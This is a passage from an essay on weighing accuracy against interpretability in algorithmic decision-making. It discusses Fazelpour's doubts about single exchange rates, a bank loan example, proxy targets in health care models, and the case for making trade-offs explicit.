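Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that citizens may not want a right to an explanation that applies in all circumstances. The European rule is narrower and covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, so it would normally exclude a diagnosis that a doctor makes with a model's help.

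### One exchange rate for several purposes

The cost formula converts everything to a single scale. Fazelpour gives reasons to distrust such conversions. People usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as trust, safety or a fair procedure, and a model that serves one purpose may fail another. He cites a study by Lu and colleagues in which people lost trust in predictions when they learned that a simple decision tree had made them. That tree would count as highly interpretable if measured by reading time.

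A single exchange rate can also conceal who gains and who loses. Suppose a bank replaces an explainable model with a more accurate black box. It saves 3 per application through fewer bad loans, while refused applicants lose explanations worth 2 per application. The total cost falls by 1, so the black box is the better choice under the formula, even though the bank gets all of the gain and the applicants bear all of the loss. If explanations were worth twice as much, the explainable model would be the better choice. A seemingly technical disagreement about the value of an explanation is therefore largely about what the bank owes its applicants.

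The error rate can also mislead when a model predicts a stand-in for what the analyst cares about. Fazelpour describes a health care model that used spending on patients as a measure of how ill they were. Spending was a particularly unreliable measure of need for Black patients, so a low error rate in predicting it did not mean that the model identified the people who needed care. Multiplying that error rate by the cost of an error would give a precise figure that did not measure the cost of misjudging patients' needs.

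The best defence of a budget is that it makes the trade-off explicit. An organisation that picks a model without calculating anything still accepts an exchange rate between errors, time and explanations, but nobody can see it. Once a court knows that its points rule treats one missed court date as less harmful than 50 bail requirements, defendants and prosecutors can argue about that number. Kleinberg and colleagues, whom Fazelpour quotes, make a similar case for algorithms in general, which they say can "precisely quantify trade-offs among society's different goals". They add that auditors must be able to examine the choice of outcome, the features and the objective.

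Fazelpour is sceptical of the word "precisely", because a model's accuracy does not determine how good the decisions people make with it will be. He also points out that vagueness can be useful. Managers who disagree about what makes a good applicant might never agree if they had to put a number on each quality first, but they may be able to agree on a loosely worded standard and settle the difficult cases as they arise.

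The defence is convincing for costs that the organisation bears and can measure, such as its employees' time and its own losses from errors. When costs fall on others, the analyst can keep the budget explicit by reporting those costs separately instead of adding them to the organisation's. In the bank's case, the board would see a saving of 3 for the bank and a loss of 2 for refused applicants. It could still choose the black box, but it would have to defend that choice to those applicants.
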